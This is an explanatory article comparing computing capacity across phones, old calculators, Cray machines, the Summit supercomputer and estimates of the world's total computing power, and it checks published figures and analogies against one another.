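MacRumors calls memory bandwidth the main constraint on running language models on a phone. To generate each token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the phone has to read nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 3 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 3 gigabytes. The iPhone 18 Pro can read 115 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 38 tokens per second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so this rate requires 2.3×10¹¹ operations per second, about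 0.3% of the Neural Engine's inferred rating.

### Two ways to compare a phone with a calculator

The *Calculator Performance Index* includes results for Free42, an app that imitates the HP-42S, a calculator from 1988. The original HP-42S scored 13. Free42 scored 139,000 on a Nexus 5, an Android phone from 2013, so the phone ran the same program about 10,700 times as fast.

Dividing the iPhone 18 Pro's GPU peak by the HP-42S's 28 arithmetic operations per second gives a much larger ratio, 10¹¹. Part of the difference comes from using a phone 13 years newer, but software accounts for a large part too. With the correction for the index's low operation count, Free42 performed about 300,000 arithmetic operations per second on the Nexus 5. Longbottom measured 6.3×10⁸ FLOP/s on LINPACK for a 2013 device that appears to have the same type of processor. This splits the larger ratio into three steps:

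| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the HP-42S to Free42 on a Nexus 5, running the same program | 10,700 |
| From Free42 to LINPACK on one core of a similar chip | 2,100 |
| From that LINPACK result to the iPhone 18 Pro's GPU peak in 32-bit arithmetic | 4,600 |
| All three steps multiplied | 1.0×10¹¹ |

The first factor is the improvement for someone running HP-42S programs on a phone. The second is mostly the time spent interpreting the calculator program and computing slow functions such as logarithms, both of which LINPACK avoids. The third combines newer hardware with a change from the CPU to the GPU, from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, and from measured to peak speed.

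The full ratio of 10¹¹ therefore compares the phone's theoretical limit with what the calculator achieved in practice. It does not mean that a given calculation finishes 10¹¹ times sooner on the phone. In a 2012 Slashdot discussion, a commenter equated a Samsung phone with "a couple of billion" HP-45 calculators, with the caveat that this ignored differences between types of FLOP/s.

### Phones and Cray supercomputers

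Longbottom, who evaluated the Cray-1 for the British government in the late 1970s, tested the popular claim that a phone outperforms an old supercomputer. He compared the Cray-1, which cost $7 million and had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s, with later devices on three benchmarks. The Livermore Loops are 24 short pieces of scientific code, which buyers used to verify the first Cray-1's performance. Whetstone is a mix of simple calculations, and the third benchmark is an early version of LINPACK that solves only 100 equations.

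| Benchmark, one core | Cray-1, million FLOP/s | 2012 Android tablet | 2021 Android phone | Phone ÷ Cray-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore Loops, average | 11.9 | 20 | 1,468 | 123 |
| LINPACK, 100 equations | 27 | 11 | 1,986 | 74 |
| Whetstone | 6 (estimated) | 22 | 905 | 151 |

The claim is clearly true of the 2021 phone, whose lead over the Cray-1 on Whetstone grew to 757 times with all eight cores in use. The 2012 tablet was slower than the Cray-1 on LINPACK. A later result for the same type of processor at the same clock rate was 101 million FLOP/s, nine times the tablet's, so software or other hardware changes can matter as much as the type of processor.

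The phone's lead also depends on how well a program suits the Cray-1, which was fastest when it could apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The phone's best speed on any of the Livermore Loops was 20 times the Cray-1's best, while its worst was 428 times the Cray-1's worst. Longbottom rewrote Whetstone for the Cray-1's vector hardware, which raised the machine's speed on it from 6 to 47 million FLOP/s. The phone's speed on the ordinary version is only 19 times the higher figure, although a rewritten version might also run faster on the phone.

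The Cray-2 of 1985 had four processors and a peak of 1.9×10⁹ FLOP/s. A 2015 infographic by the technology site Experts Exchange rated it equal to an iPhone 4. The site compared FLOP/s ratings, which it said "avoided any differences in microarchitectures" (processor designs). But the result depends on which of the iPhone 4's ratings is used. Its GPU has a 32-bit peak of at least 6.4×10⁹ FLOP/s, more than three times the Cray-2's. Its CPU has the same 800 MHz clock as the 2012 tablet's but an older design, so it would probably manage no more than the tablet's 10⁸ FLOP/s on 64-bit LINPACK, a nineteenth of the Cray-2's peak.

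Whetstone results make a fairer comparison because they are measured speeds for both machines. One Cray-2 processor scored 26 on the ordinary version and 425 on the vector version, in millions of the benchmark's own instructions per second. The better of the two 2012 tablet results was 687 on the ordinary version. That is faster than one Cray-2 processor but slower than four running vector code, which could score up to 1,700. The infographic's claim is therefore plausible to within an order of magnitude, but whether it holds depends on the program.

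Other comparisons with the Cray-2 mix units. Adobe's *Fast-forward* (2022) says an iPhone 12 is about 5,000 times as fast, but its figure of 11 trillion operations per second is the rating of the phone's Neural Engine, which works in low precision. The phone's GPU has a 32-bit peak of 7.5×10¹¹ FLOP/s, about 390 times the Cray-2's. Hackaday (2026) says an iPhone 17 reaches "slightly more" than the Cray-2's 1.9×10⁹ FLOP/s, perhaps as a joke, since Zakharko measured a thousand times as much on that phone's GPU.

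Arithmetic was also only part of what made these machines supercomputers. A reader commenting on Ritholtz's *A Supercomputer In Your Pocket* (2015), which reposted a chart of such comparisons, argued that supercomputers could move "rivers of data" while a phone has a "garden hose". Longbottom's LINPACK test does not settle this, because its 100 equations take up only 80 kilobytes and can stay in a phone's fast internal memory. But the reader was right that a phone can move less data relative to its arithmetic speed. The Cray-1 could read one 64-bit number from memory for every two FLOP at its peak, while the iPhone 18 Pro can read one 32-bit number for every hundred FLOP at its GPU's peak. The iPhone has about 18,000 times the Cray-1's peak arithmetic speed, but only 180 times its memory bandwidth.

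## The Summit supercomputer

Oak Ridge National Laboratory unveiled Summit on 8 June 2018. IBM built it from 4,608 nodes, each a server with two IBM POWER9 central processors and six Nvidia V100 graphics processors, for a total of 9,216 CPUs and 27,648 GPUs. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) ran the machine, which covered as much floor as two tennis courts. Its cooling system circulated more than 4,000 gallons of water a minute to carry away about 13 megawatts of heat.

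Comparisons written between 2018 and 2020 often use Summit because it led four TOP500 lists in a row, from June 2018 to November 2019. Anyone who needed an example of the world's fastest computer in those years, such as a textbook writer comparing computers with the brain, would have picked it. Summit also got more press than most supercomputers because it took first place from Chinese machines, which had held it since 2013. MIT Technology Review's *The world's most powerful supercomputer is tailor made for the AI era* (2018) also reported that the Oak Ridge team called it the first supercomputer designed from the ground up for AI. Oak Ridge gave journalists a round number, 200 petaFLOP/s (2×10¹⁷ FLOP/s), and an analogy they could copy.

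That number is only one of Summit's ratings:

| Rating | Precision | Type of figure | Operations per second | Height at 1 cm per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG, 2018 | 64-bit | Measured, limited by memory | 2.93×10¹⁵ | 15.5 cm |
| LINPACK, June 2018 | 64-bit | Measured | 1.223×10¹⁷ | 17.1 cm |
| LINPACK, November 2018 | 64-bit | Measured | 1.435×10¹⁷ | 17.2 cm |
| LINPACK, 2019 (final) | 64-bit | Measured | 1.486×10¹⁷ | 17.2 cm |
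| Official peak | 64-bit | Calculated | 2.0×10¹⁷ | 17.3 cm |
| Mixed-precision LINPACK, 2019 | 16-bit and higher | Measured | 4.5×10¹⁷ | 17.7 cm |
| Genomics run, 2018 | 16-bit and 32-bit | Measured | 1.88×10¹⁸ | 18.3 cm |
| Low-precision peak | 16-bit and 32-bit | Calculated | 3.3×10¹⁸ | 18.5 cm |

The highest figure is about 1,100 times the lowest. Even the 64-bit figures differ by a factor of 68.

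### The 64-bit peak

Nearly all of the peak comes from the GPUs. A V100 has 2,560 arithmetic units for 64-bit numbers, and each can do a multiplication and an addition in one clock cycle. At 1.53 GHz, that is 7.8×10¹² FLOP/s. The total for all 27,648 GPUs is 2.16×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the 215 petaFLOP/s that TOP500's *Summit Up and Running at Oak Ridge, Claims First Exascale Application* gives for the GPUs alone.

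The official peak for the whole machine is therefore lower than the peak of its GPUs. OLCF's fact sheet also lists 42×10¹² FLOP/s per node, which comes to only 1.94×10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 4,608 nodes. These differences of about 10%, or half a millimetre on the axis, probably come from rounding and different assumptions about the clock rate.

### What the LINPACK scores count

Solving n equations in n unknowns by the standard method takes about ⅔n³ FLOP. A LINPACK score is this number divided by the time the machine took, so it can be calculated from n and the running time without counting operations inside the chips.

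*Summit* (2019), a blog's copy of the TOP500 entry for the November 2018 run, gives n as 16,693,248. The calculation therefore needed 3.1×10²¹ FLOP and must have taken six hours at 1.435×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The grid of coefficients had 2.8×10¹⁴ entries of 8 bytes each, or 2.2 petabytes, which filled about 80% of the machine's memory.

Summit's score rose by 22% between its first entry and its last, partly because later runs used more of the machine. TOP500 counts each of a V100's 80 processing blocks as a core, so a full node, with two 22-core CPUs and six V100s, has 524 cores. The 2,282,544 cores in TOP500 (2018) correspond to 4,356 nodes, the November 2018 entry to 4,576, and the 2,414,592 cores in TOP500 (2019) to all 4,608.

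The number of nodes grew by about 6%. Each node's speed grew by 15%, from 28.1 to 32.2 trillion FLOP/s, presumably because engineers had tuned the software and the machine's settings. The final score was 74% of the official peak.

### HPCG and the speed of memory

HPCG, short for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, also solves a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, but each equation involves at most 27 of the unknowns. Such systems are common in simulations of heat or airflow, where each point in space directly affects only its neighbours. The computer stores only the nonzero coefficients, so it does far less arithmetic for each number it reads.

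In the LINPACK run, Summit performed about 11 million FLOP for every coefficient in the grid, and the GPUs could reuse numbers many times after loading them into fast on-chip memory. In the main step of HPCG, a GPU does one multiplication and one addition with each coefficient before reading the next.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

1. Each coefficient takes up 8 bytes, plus 4 bytes to record which unknown it belongs to. The GPU therefore reads 12 bytes for every 2 FLOP.
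2. A V100 can read about 900 gigabytes per second from its main memory, enough for 1.5×10¹¹ FLOP/s.
3. For 27,648 GPUs, the limit is 4.1×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 2% of Summit's peak.

Summit's measured result on HPCG was 2.93×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which the HPCG ranking lists as 1.5% of peak. The percentage is low mainly because memory limits the speed. The program reached about 70% of what the memory allows, so faster arithmetic units would hardly have changed the result.

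At peak speed, Summit's GPUs can read one 64-bit number from memory for every 70 FLOP they perform. That ratio is closer to the iPhone 18 Pro's than to the Cray-1's, which was one number for every two FLOP.

### Low precision and the genomics run

The two highest ratings depend on tensor cores, circuits that Nvidia added to the V100 for training neural networks. A tensor core multiplies small grids of 16-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32-bit arithmetic. Each V100 has 640 tensor cores, and each core does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. At 1.53 GHz, one GPU can do 1.25×10¹⁴ of these operations per second, 16 times its 64-bit peak.

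All 27,648 GPUs together would reach 3.46×10¹⁸ operations per second. The laboratory's launch announcement, republished as Exascale Computing Project's *ORNL Launches Summit Supercomputer* (2018), gives 3.3×10¹⁸. OLCF's fact sheet describes low precision as "potentially quadrupling Summit's performance to exascale levels", but four times 200 petaFLOP/s is only 0.8×10¹⁸, which is below the exascale threshold of 10¹⁸.

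The mixed-precision version of LINPACK finds an approximate solution in 16-bit arithmetic, calculates the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic, and uses the error to correct the solution. A few rounds of correction are usually enough to reach 64-bit accuracy. Summit's first score on this test, in 2019, was 450 petaFLOP/s, according to OLCF's *Benchmarking Mixed Precision Performance* (2021). Oak Ridge researchers later roughly tripled Summit's score to 1.41×10¹⁸ FLOP/s through new software alone.

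The genomics run used CoMet, a program that looks for links between genes by comparing their variants across a population. It counts how often particular combinations of variants occur. Wayne Joubert, the code's lead developer, realised that he could do this counting by multiplying grids of numbers. If 1 means a variant is present and 0 means it is absent, the product of two entries is 1 only when both variants are present. Adding up these products across the population gives the count.

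Each variant needs only two bits, so most of a 16-bit number is wasted, but the tensor cores were fast enough to make up for it. Joubert wrote the new version in two weeks and spent another month optimising it, according to OLCF's *Mixed Precision* (2018). On 4,000 nodes it reached 1.88×10¹⁸ operations per second, or 78 trillion per GPU. After more tuning it reached 2.36×10¹⁸ on 4,560 nodes.

The operation count makes the improvement look larger than it was. The genomics figure is about nine times Summit's 64-bit peak, but according to Joubert (2018), the tensor-core method made only 4.13 times as many comparisons per second as CoMet's older method. The older method compared the bits directly with logical operations, which would add almost nothing to a FLOP/s count.

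### Checking the analogies

According to OLCF's *Summit by the Numbers* (2018), if everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need 305 days to match one second of Summit's work. This is right, since 305 days is 2.64×10⁷ seconds, and dividing Summit's 2×10¹⁷ calculations by this gives 7.6 billion people, about the world's population in 2018. Nvidia's version rounds the time up to a year, which is about 20% too long.

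One person doing a calculation every second would need 2×10¹⁷ seconds to match one second of Summit's work. *This Supercomputer Can Calculate in 1 Second*, an article from Live Science, correctly converts this to 2.3 trillion days, or 6.35 billion years. Gizmodo's *The World's Most Powerful Supercomputer Is an Absolute Beast* gives 63 billion years and credits the figure to *The New York Times*. The *Times* article, as republished by WRAL TechWire, gives 6.3 billion, so Gizmodo probably dropped the decimal point when copying it. Gizmodo also converts 200 petaFLOP/s to 20 quadrillion calculations per second instead of 200 quadrillion.

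Quartz made a much larger error when it reported that about 6.3 billion people each doing a single calculation would equal one second of Summit's work. Summit's peak is 2×10¹⁷ calculations per second, so the claim is wrong by a factor of 3.2×10⁷, which is about the number of seconds in a year. The writer probably mixed up two correct statements: at one calculation per second, one person would need 6.3 billion years to match one second of Summit's work, and 6.3 billion people would need one year.

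If Quartz's figure were right, Summit would be only about three times as fast as one core of the mid-priced 2021 Android phone on LINPACK. The article also equates 200 petaFLOP/s with 200,000 gigaFLOP/s, which is too low by a factor of a thousand.

Even the correct versions assume unrealistically fast people, since nobody can multiply two sixteen-digit numbers in a second. A person with pen and paper needs 500 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and at that speed the 305 days become about 420 years. The result also depends on which performance rating is used. At one calculation per second, the world's population would need four and a half days to match one second of Summit's work at its HPCG rating, and nearly 14 years to match one second at its low-precision peak.

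The *Times* also compared Summit to one laptop for each person in 20 stadiums of 100,000 people, or two million laptops at 10¹¹ FLOP/s each. Gizmodo's comparison, that Summit was a million times as fast as a typical laptop, implies laptops twice that fast. Both speeds are reasonable, since a four-core laptop processor of the time had a 64-bit peak of roughly 2×10¹¹ FLOP/s.

For phones, the number needed to match Summit depends more on precision. Summit's 64-bit peak equals that of about 1.25 million iPhone 18 Pros, counting only their fast CPU cores. In 16-bit arithmetic, Summit's tensor cores match the Neural Engines of about 94,000 of these phones.

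### Retirement, and the fastest machines of 2026

OLCF had planned to shut Summit down in 2023, after five years of service. Its successor, Frontier, was already running. But Summit was still the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the United States, and the data centre had room for it for another year. OLCF's *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024) describes some of the 108 research projects that used the extra time, including simulations of merging black holes and of a virus inside an airborne droplet. Summit shut down on 15 November 2024 (OLCF, 2024).

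LineShine leads the newest TOP500 list, from November 2026. The size of its lead over Summit depends on the test. CHIE-4, a cluster that the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 AI chips, is a useful third entry because its 64-bit LINPACK score is close to Summit's.

| Machine | LINPACK, 64-bit | HPCG, 64-bit | Mixed-precision LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 1.49×10¹⁷ | 2.93×10¹⁵ | 1.41×10¹⁸ |
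| LineShine | 2.20×10¹⁸ | 2.20×10¹⁶ | 7.92×10¹⁸ |
| CHIE-4 | 1.35×10¹⁷ | 3.76×10¹⁵ | 3.3×10¹⁸ |

LineShine is 15 times as fast as Summit on LINPACK, but only 7.5 times as fast on HPCG and 5.6 times as fast in mixed precision. TOP500 (2026) attributes its modest gain from lower precision to its design, which has no GPUs. LineShine drew 42 megawatts on LINPACK, compared with Summit's 10, so it does about three and a half times as much 64-bit arithmetic for the same energy.

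CHIE-4 ranked 21st in June 2026, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Its core count corresponds to 4,088 GPUs, about a seventh as many as Summit had. CHIE-4 is slightly slower than Summit on 64-bit LINPACK but more than twice as fast in mixed precision. A chart of 64-bit speeds would show almost none of the eight years of progress in AI hardware between the two machines.

Microsoft's Eagle, a larger cluster of AI chips, ranks seventh with 5.61×10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 64-bit LINPACK. Its core count corresponds to 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at 1.979×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so Eagle's 8-bit peak is 2.8×10¹⁹, about 50 times its LINPACK score. On an axis that mixed the two ratings, Eagle could appear either below LineShine or well above it.

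The ranking is also incomplete, because owners choose whether to submit results. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* lists China's national laboratories among the owners that do not submit them. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought LineShine's first place might reveal more about China's wish to show it can build its own computing systems than about its position in AI.

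Large private AI clusters could probably beat LineShine's LINPACK score. Eagle's score is 39 trillion FLOP/s per H100, so about 56,000 H100s would match LineShine if they worked together as efficiently as Eagle's do. The AI company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024. At Eagle's rate, that cluster would score 3.9×10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 26 times Summit's final result. The cluster's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is 2×10²⁰ operations per second.

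## All the world's computers, 1986 to 2007

Nobody can run a benchmark on every computer in the world, so a world total has to be estimated by counting machines and multiplying by their speeds. Martin Hilbert of the University of Southern California and Priscila López of the Open University of Catalonia did this for 1986 to 2007, as part of a larger study of how much information people could store, communicate and compute. Their article appeared in *Science* in February 2011, and Leitl (2011) copied it to a mailing list within a week, in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*. Its best-known computing figure is 6.4×10¹⁸ instructions per second for 2007. The same inventory gives another total 30 times as high, and writers use both as the capacity of the world's computers.

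### Counting the machines

Hilbert and López divided computers into two groups. General-purpose computers do whatever their users tell them to. They are PCs, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, videogame consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do a fixed job inside another device. The inventory includes three kinds: signal processors, which convert between analogue and digital signals in equipment such as modems and CD players; microcontrollers, which run microwave ovens and parts of cars; and graphics processors. One device can add to both groups, as a PC does with its general-purpose main processor and its application-specific graphics chip.

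In his 2014 follow-up, Hilbert lists 66 subtypes of computing device, each with its own performance.

The devices in use in any year differ in age and therefore in speed, which complicates adding up their capacity. Suppose people buy 100 million PCs a year and keep each for three years, and that the last three years' models run at 1,000, 1,600 and 2,500 MIPS. Their combined capacity is 5.1×10¹¹ MIPS. Rating all 300 million at the newest model's speed would give 7.5×10¹¹, almost 50% too much. Hilbert and López avoided this error by using a separate speed for each year's devices.

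The study used 1,120 sources, about 300 of them for computation. They included United Nations databases, market research, manufacturers' specifications and lists kept by individuals, such as Longbottom's collection of computer speeds. According to the 2011 article, the two researchers filled gaps by interpolation and looked for a reasonable middle value when sources disagreed. For countries without data, they used typical profiles, with at least one for developed countries and one for the rest of the world.

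### Why the computing figures are less solid

The 2011 article calls its estimates for computation "less solid" than those for storage and communication. Storage and communication are measured in bits, a unit based on information theory, and the researchers could also adjust those estimates for better compression software, so that disks from 1986 and 2007 are compared by how much content they could hold. A disk that held one megabyte of video in 2007 would have held only 0.017 megabytes' worth in 1986, assuming that nobody compressed video then.

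No accepted theory provides an equivalent unit for computation, because the amount of useful work a computer does depends on the algorithm it runs. Hilbert and López found no statistics on how often each type of device ran each algorithm, so they could not adjust for better algorithms and estimated hardware capacity alone. Their totals therefore leave out algorithmic improvements, although they reckoned that doubling an algorithm's speed equals about 18 months of hardware progress.

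Hilbert and López chose MIPS because most of the available speeds from the 1980s and 1990s were in that unit. SPEC replaces its benchmarks too often to provide one consistent series. The MIPS ratings come from Dhrystone 1.1, a short test program with no floating-point arithmetic, and the researchers acknowledge that such ratings can favour some computer designs over others. Dhrystone ratings normally compare a computer's speed with that of the VAX-11/780, which counts as a nominal 1 MIPS. A total of 6.4×10¹² MIPS is therefore closer to the combined speed of 6.4 trillion VAX-11/780s than to a literal count of instructions. Supercomputers and graphics chips were usually rated in FLOP/s, so the researchers converted those ratings to MIPS.

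### Growth from 1986 to 2007

General-purpose capacity rose from 3.0×10⁸ MIPS in 1986 to 6.4×10¹² MIPS in 2007. The table's application-specific figures for 1993 and 2000 are the published totals minus the general-purpose figures.

| Year | General-purpose, instructions per second | Application-specific | Both groups | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0×10¹⁴ | 4.3×10¹⁴ | 7.3×10¹⁴ | 41% |
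| 1993 | 4.4×10¹⁵ | 1.8×10¹⁶ | 2.25×10¹⁶ | 20% |
| 2000 | 2.9×10¹⁷ | 1.5×10¹⁸ | 1.8×10¹⁸ | 16% |
| 2007 | 6.4×10¹⁸ | 1.9×10²⁰ | 1.96×10²⁰ | 3% |

General-purpose capacity grew 21,000-fold in 21 years, or 61% a year. The 58% in the article's abstract is the growth per person. Application-specific capacity grew 440,000-fold, or 86% a year.

Most of this growth came from faster devices. Hilbert found that the number of general-purpose devices rose by 8% a year and their average performance by 49%. Over 21 years, these rates produced about five times as many devices, which were on average about 4,300 times as fast. Application-specific devices became about 16 times as numerous and 29,000 times as fast, mainly because of graphics chips.

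Pocket calculators had the largest share of the world's general-purpose computing power in 1986, ahead of PCs with about a third. PCs' share rose to 86% by 2000, then fell to 66% by 2007 as game consoles reached 25% and phones 6%.

### Two figures of 41%

In 1986, the world's computing capacity was 7.3×10¹⁴ instructions per second. General-purpose computers had 3.0×10¹⁴ of that, or 41%. Calculators had 1.2×10¹⁴ of the general-purpose capacity, which happens to be 41% as well, so they had about 17% of all computing capacity.

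Calculators had 41% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity in 1986. Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World Is Equivalent to One Human* misreported this as "41 percent of all computations were still done by calculator". That leaves out application-specific chips, which had more than half of the total capacity, and it treats capacity as work done, though most calculators are unused most of the time. When Hilbert and López adjusted for use, servers and mainframes had 89% of general-purpose capacity in 1986, so calculators, PCs and consoles together had only about 11%.

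Even the correct 17% is uncertain because it depends on the instruction rate assumed for each calculator. If the assumed rate were ten times too high, calculators would have had about 6.5% of general-purpose capacity instead of 41%, and under 3% of the total.

### Capacity in use

The growth table shows installed capacity. To estimate effective capacity, Hilbert and López multiplied the capacity of general-purpose computers by the share of time people used them. The result was between 5.8% and 9.1% of installed capacity. For 2007, that is between 3.7×10¹⁷ and 5.8×10¹⁷ instructions per second, so people had 11 to 17 times as much capacity as they used.

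| General-purpose computers, 2007 | Installed, instructions per second | Share of installed capacity | Share of effective capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | 4.2×10¹⁸ | 66% | 52% |
| Videogame consoles | 1.6×10¹⁸ | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones | 3.7×10¹⁷ | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 1.9×10¹⁷ | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 1.9×10¹⁶ | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 1.9×10¹⁵ | 0.03% | 0% |

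Supercomputers gain the most from the adjustment, since they run day and night. Hilbert and López estimated that servers were in use a third of the time. The shares for PCs imply only 1.1 to 1.7 hours of use a day. In 1986 the adjustment made an even bigger difference to servers and mainframes, which had about 17% of installed capacity but 89% of effective capacity.

Naik reverses the two smallest installed shares, giving 0.3% for calculators and 0.03% for supercomputers. This can't be right, because supercomputers had 4% of effective capacity. With 0.03% of installed capacity, they would have at most 0.03 ÷ 5.8, or 0.5%, of effective capacity, even if they ran without a break. To reach 4%, they would need an installed share of at least 0.23%.

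The figure of 6.4×10¹⁸ computations per second is the installed capacity of general-purpose computers. Naik also describes it as an estimate of the computations they actually carried out, but they carried out less than a tenth as many.

Even the effective figure is an upper limit on the work done, because a PC counts as in use while its owner reads a document and its processor is almost idle. Hilbert and López call this "gross" use and had no worldwide data on how busy the processors were. They warn that the method favours devices such as phones, which do little during long periods of use, over supercomputers, which are busy throughout. They could estimate the difference for internet connections. The average user in 2007 spent 96 minutes a day online, but the data sent and received would have taken only 9 minutes at full speed.

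### The effect of graphics chips

In 1986 microcontrollers had 90% of the world's application-specific computing capacity. By 2007, according to the 2011 article, graphics chips had 97% of it, or 1.84×10²⁰ instructions per second. That was 94% of the world's general-purpose and application-specific capacity combined, so an error in converting graphics chips' ratings to MIPS would change the world total almost in proportion.

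| Graphics capacity in 2007 | World total, instructions per second | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.96×10²⁰ | 3% |
| One third of the published figure | 7.3×10¹⁹ | 9% |
| One tenth of the published figure | 3.0×10¹⁹ | 21% |
| Left out | 1.2×10¹⁹ | 53% |

Graphics chips account for the entire fall in the general-purpose share from 41% to 3%. Without them, the share would have risen from 41–44% in 1986 to 53% in 2007.

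A comparison on Hilbert's website suggests how Hilbert and López converted between instructions and FLOP. They put the world's general-purpose capacity in 2007 at more than 25,000 times that of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This implies that Watson ran about 2.6×10¹⁴ instructions per second. IBM rated Watson at 8×10¹³ FLOP/s, so they seem to have counted about three instructions per FLOP, the same ratio as in Nordhaus's data.

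If they used this ratio for graphics chips too, the chips had a combined speed of about 6×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The world had roughly a billion PCs, so that would average 6×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per PC. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, one of the fastest graphics cards of 2007, had 128 arithmetic units running at 1.35 GHz, for a peak of 3.5×10¹¹ FLOP/s. An average of a sixth of that seems high, because many PCs were several years old or had only basic graphics. The published total may well be a few times too high, but this rough check gives no reason to think it is a hundred times too high.

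The same check works better for main processors. The PCs' combined 4.2×10¹⁸ instructions per second average 4.2 billion per PC. A processor running at 2 or 3 GHz could reach that rate by completing one or two instructions per cycle.

Even with an accurate conversion, the total would combine different kinds of work. Dhrystone measures how fast a processor runs a varied sequence of instructions. A graphics chip's FLOP/s rating is usually its peak speed when doing the same calculation on many numbers at once, and in 2007 few programs used these chips for anything except pictures. People could not have used most of the 1.96×10²⁰ instructions per second to run a spreadsheet or a web server.

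In this part of the inventory, Hilbert and López wanted only to show that application-specific computers had more capacity than general-purpose ones and that the gap was growing. They describe their sample as incomplete because it leaves out simple logic circuits and other semiconductors. Even if they overestimated graphics capacity tenfold, application-specific capacity would still have been larger in 2007. The exact total is much less certain, because the missing chips make it too low while the conversion may make it too high.

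### Choosing a total for 2007

The inventory supports at least four answers to the question of how much computing power the world had in 2007:

| What the total includes | Instructions per second | Height at 1 cm per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers, while in use | 3.7×10¹⁷ to 5.8×10¹⁷ | 17.6 to 17.8 cm |
| General-purpose computers, installed | 6.4×10¹⁸ | 18.8 cm |
| The same, plus signal processors and microcontrollers | 1.2×10¹⁹ | 19.1 cm |
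| The same, plus graphics chips | 1.96×10²⁰ | 20.3 cm |

The highest total is between 340 and 530 times the lowest. If one FLOP counts as three instructions, the lowest total is slightly less than the 64-bit peak of one Summit supercomputer, and the highest is more than 300 times that peak.

The abstract of the *Science* article gives the figure of 6.4×10¹⁸, which the article compares with the nerve impulses in a human brain. Naik starts from this figure to estimate the world's capacity in 2014. AI Impacts instead compares its own estimate for a later year with 2×10²⁰, the total that includes graphics chips. A reader who took one figure from each source would see a 30-fold increase that came only from counting more types of chip.

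For a chart that also shows calculators, phones and supercomputers, 6.4×10¹⁸ is the better 2007 figure, labelled "general-purpose computers, installed". It covers the machines that people could program or direct, and it depends much less on converting FLOP/s to MIPS. The larger total better shows how much computing hardware existed, but it needs a stated uncertainty of about an order of magnitude.

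The inventory of computation ends in 2007. Hilbert and López's web page lists later updates for storage and telecommunications, but none for computing capacity.

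## All the world's computers today

Estimates of the world's total computing power for the years since 2007 are much rougher than Hilbert and López's inventory. Some extend the old growth rates, some divide the world's spending on hardware by the price of hardware, and the most careful recent estimate covers only AI chips.

### Naik's estimate for 2014

In February 2014, Naik guessed that the world's computers could perform between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP/s if they all ran at full capacity. General-purpose computers accounted for little of this. He estimated that their capacity had grown 15 to 50 times since 2007, which would bring it to at most 3×10²⁰ FLOP/s.

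Application-specific chips probably account for the difference. If their capacity had kept growing by 86% a year, it would have reached 1.5×10²² by 2014. That supports the bottom of Naik's range, but the top is nearly 70 times higher.

Naik noted that running everything at once would take a prohibitive amount of energy. He put the electricity use of all computing at about 1 petawatt-hour a year, an average of 114 gigawatts. Nvidia's GTX 750 Ti, an efficient graphics card released that same month, performed up to 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per watt in 32-bit arithmetic. At that efficiency, 10²² FLOP/s would take 460 gigawatts, and 10²⁴ would take about 17 times the world's electricity supply. The hardware could still exist, since idle chips use little power. Cost is a better test of whether it does, because someone has to pay for chips even if they sit idle.

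### The cost check

AI Impacts calculated what Naik's range would cost:

1. The cheapest hardware it knew of in 2015, graphics processors, cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s.
2. At that price, 10²² FLOP/s costs $3×10¹³. If hardware lasts three years, the world has to spend $10¹³ a year to maintain that capacity.
3. World output was about $8×10¹³ a year, so hardware would take up 13% of it. For 10²⁴ FLOP/s, the share would be 1,300%.

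AI Impacts concluded that even the bottom of Naik's range was implausible. In a blog post for the project, Grace (2016) tripled the range to allow for two more years of growth and found that the hardware would be worth between 40% and 4,000% of the world's wealth. Titan, a supercomputer built from GPUs and CPUs, didn't seem to be cheaper per computation than its parts, which suggests that large buyers didn't pay much less.

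The weak point of the cost check is its price of $3 per billion FLOP/s. The GTX 750 Ti cost $149 and had a 32-bit peak of 1.3×10¹² FLOP/s, which is 11 cents per billion. The $3 figure is closer to the price of 64-bit arithmetic on server cards of the time. At 11 cents, Naik's range would cost between 0.5% and 48% of world output a year. The top of the range is still implausible, but the cost check no longer rules out the bottom.

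### An estimate from spending and price

AI Impacts then made its own estimate for the end of 2015. It put that year's spending on hardware at $300 billion to $1,500 billion, which would buy 1×10²⁰ to 5×10²⁰ FLOP/s at $3 per billion FLOP/s. Three years of such purchases total 3×10²⁰ to 1.5×10²¹ FLOP/s.

Several of the assumptions are weak:

| Assumption | Problem | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
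| Spending of $300 billion to $1,500 billion | Statista, a data company, gave $418 billion for 2012 but $987 billion for 2013 | Unclear |
| All the money bought the cheapest computing | Much of it bought screens, batteries, storage and slower processors | Too high |
| People bought equal capacity in each of the three years | Capacity sold was probably growing; at 60% a year, the multiplier would be 2 instead of 3 | Too high |
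| Hardware lasts three years | AI Impacts had no strong evidence for this | Probably too low |
| A billion FLOP/s cost $3 | Graphics cards cost far less in 32-bit arithmetic | Too low |

The second and last assumptions could each be off by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, so the estimate may be about right only because the two errors happen to cancel.

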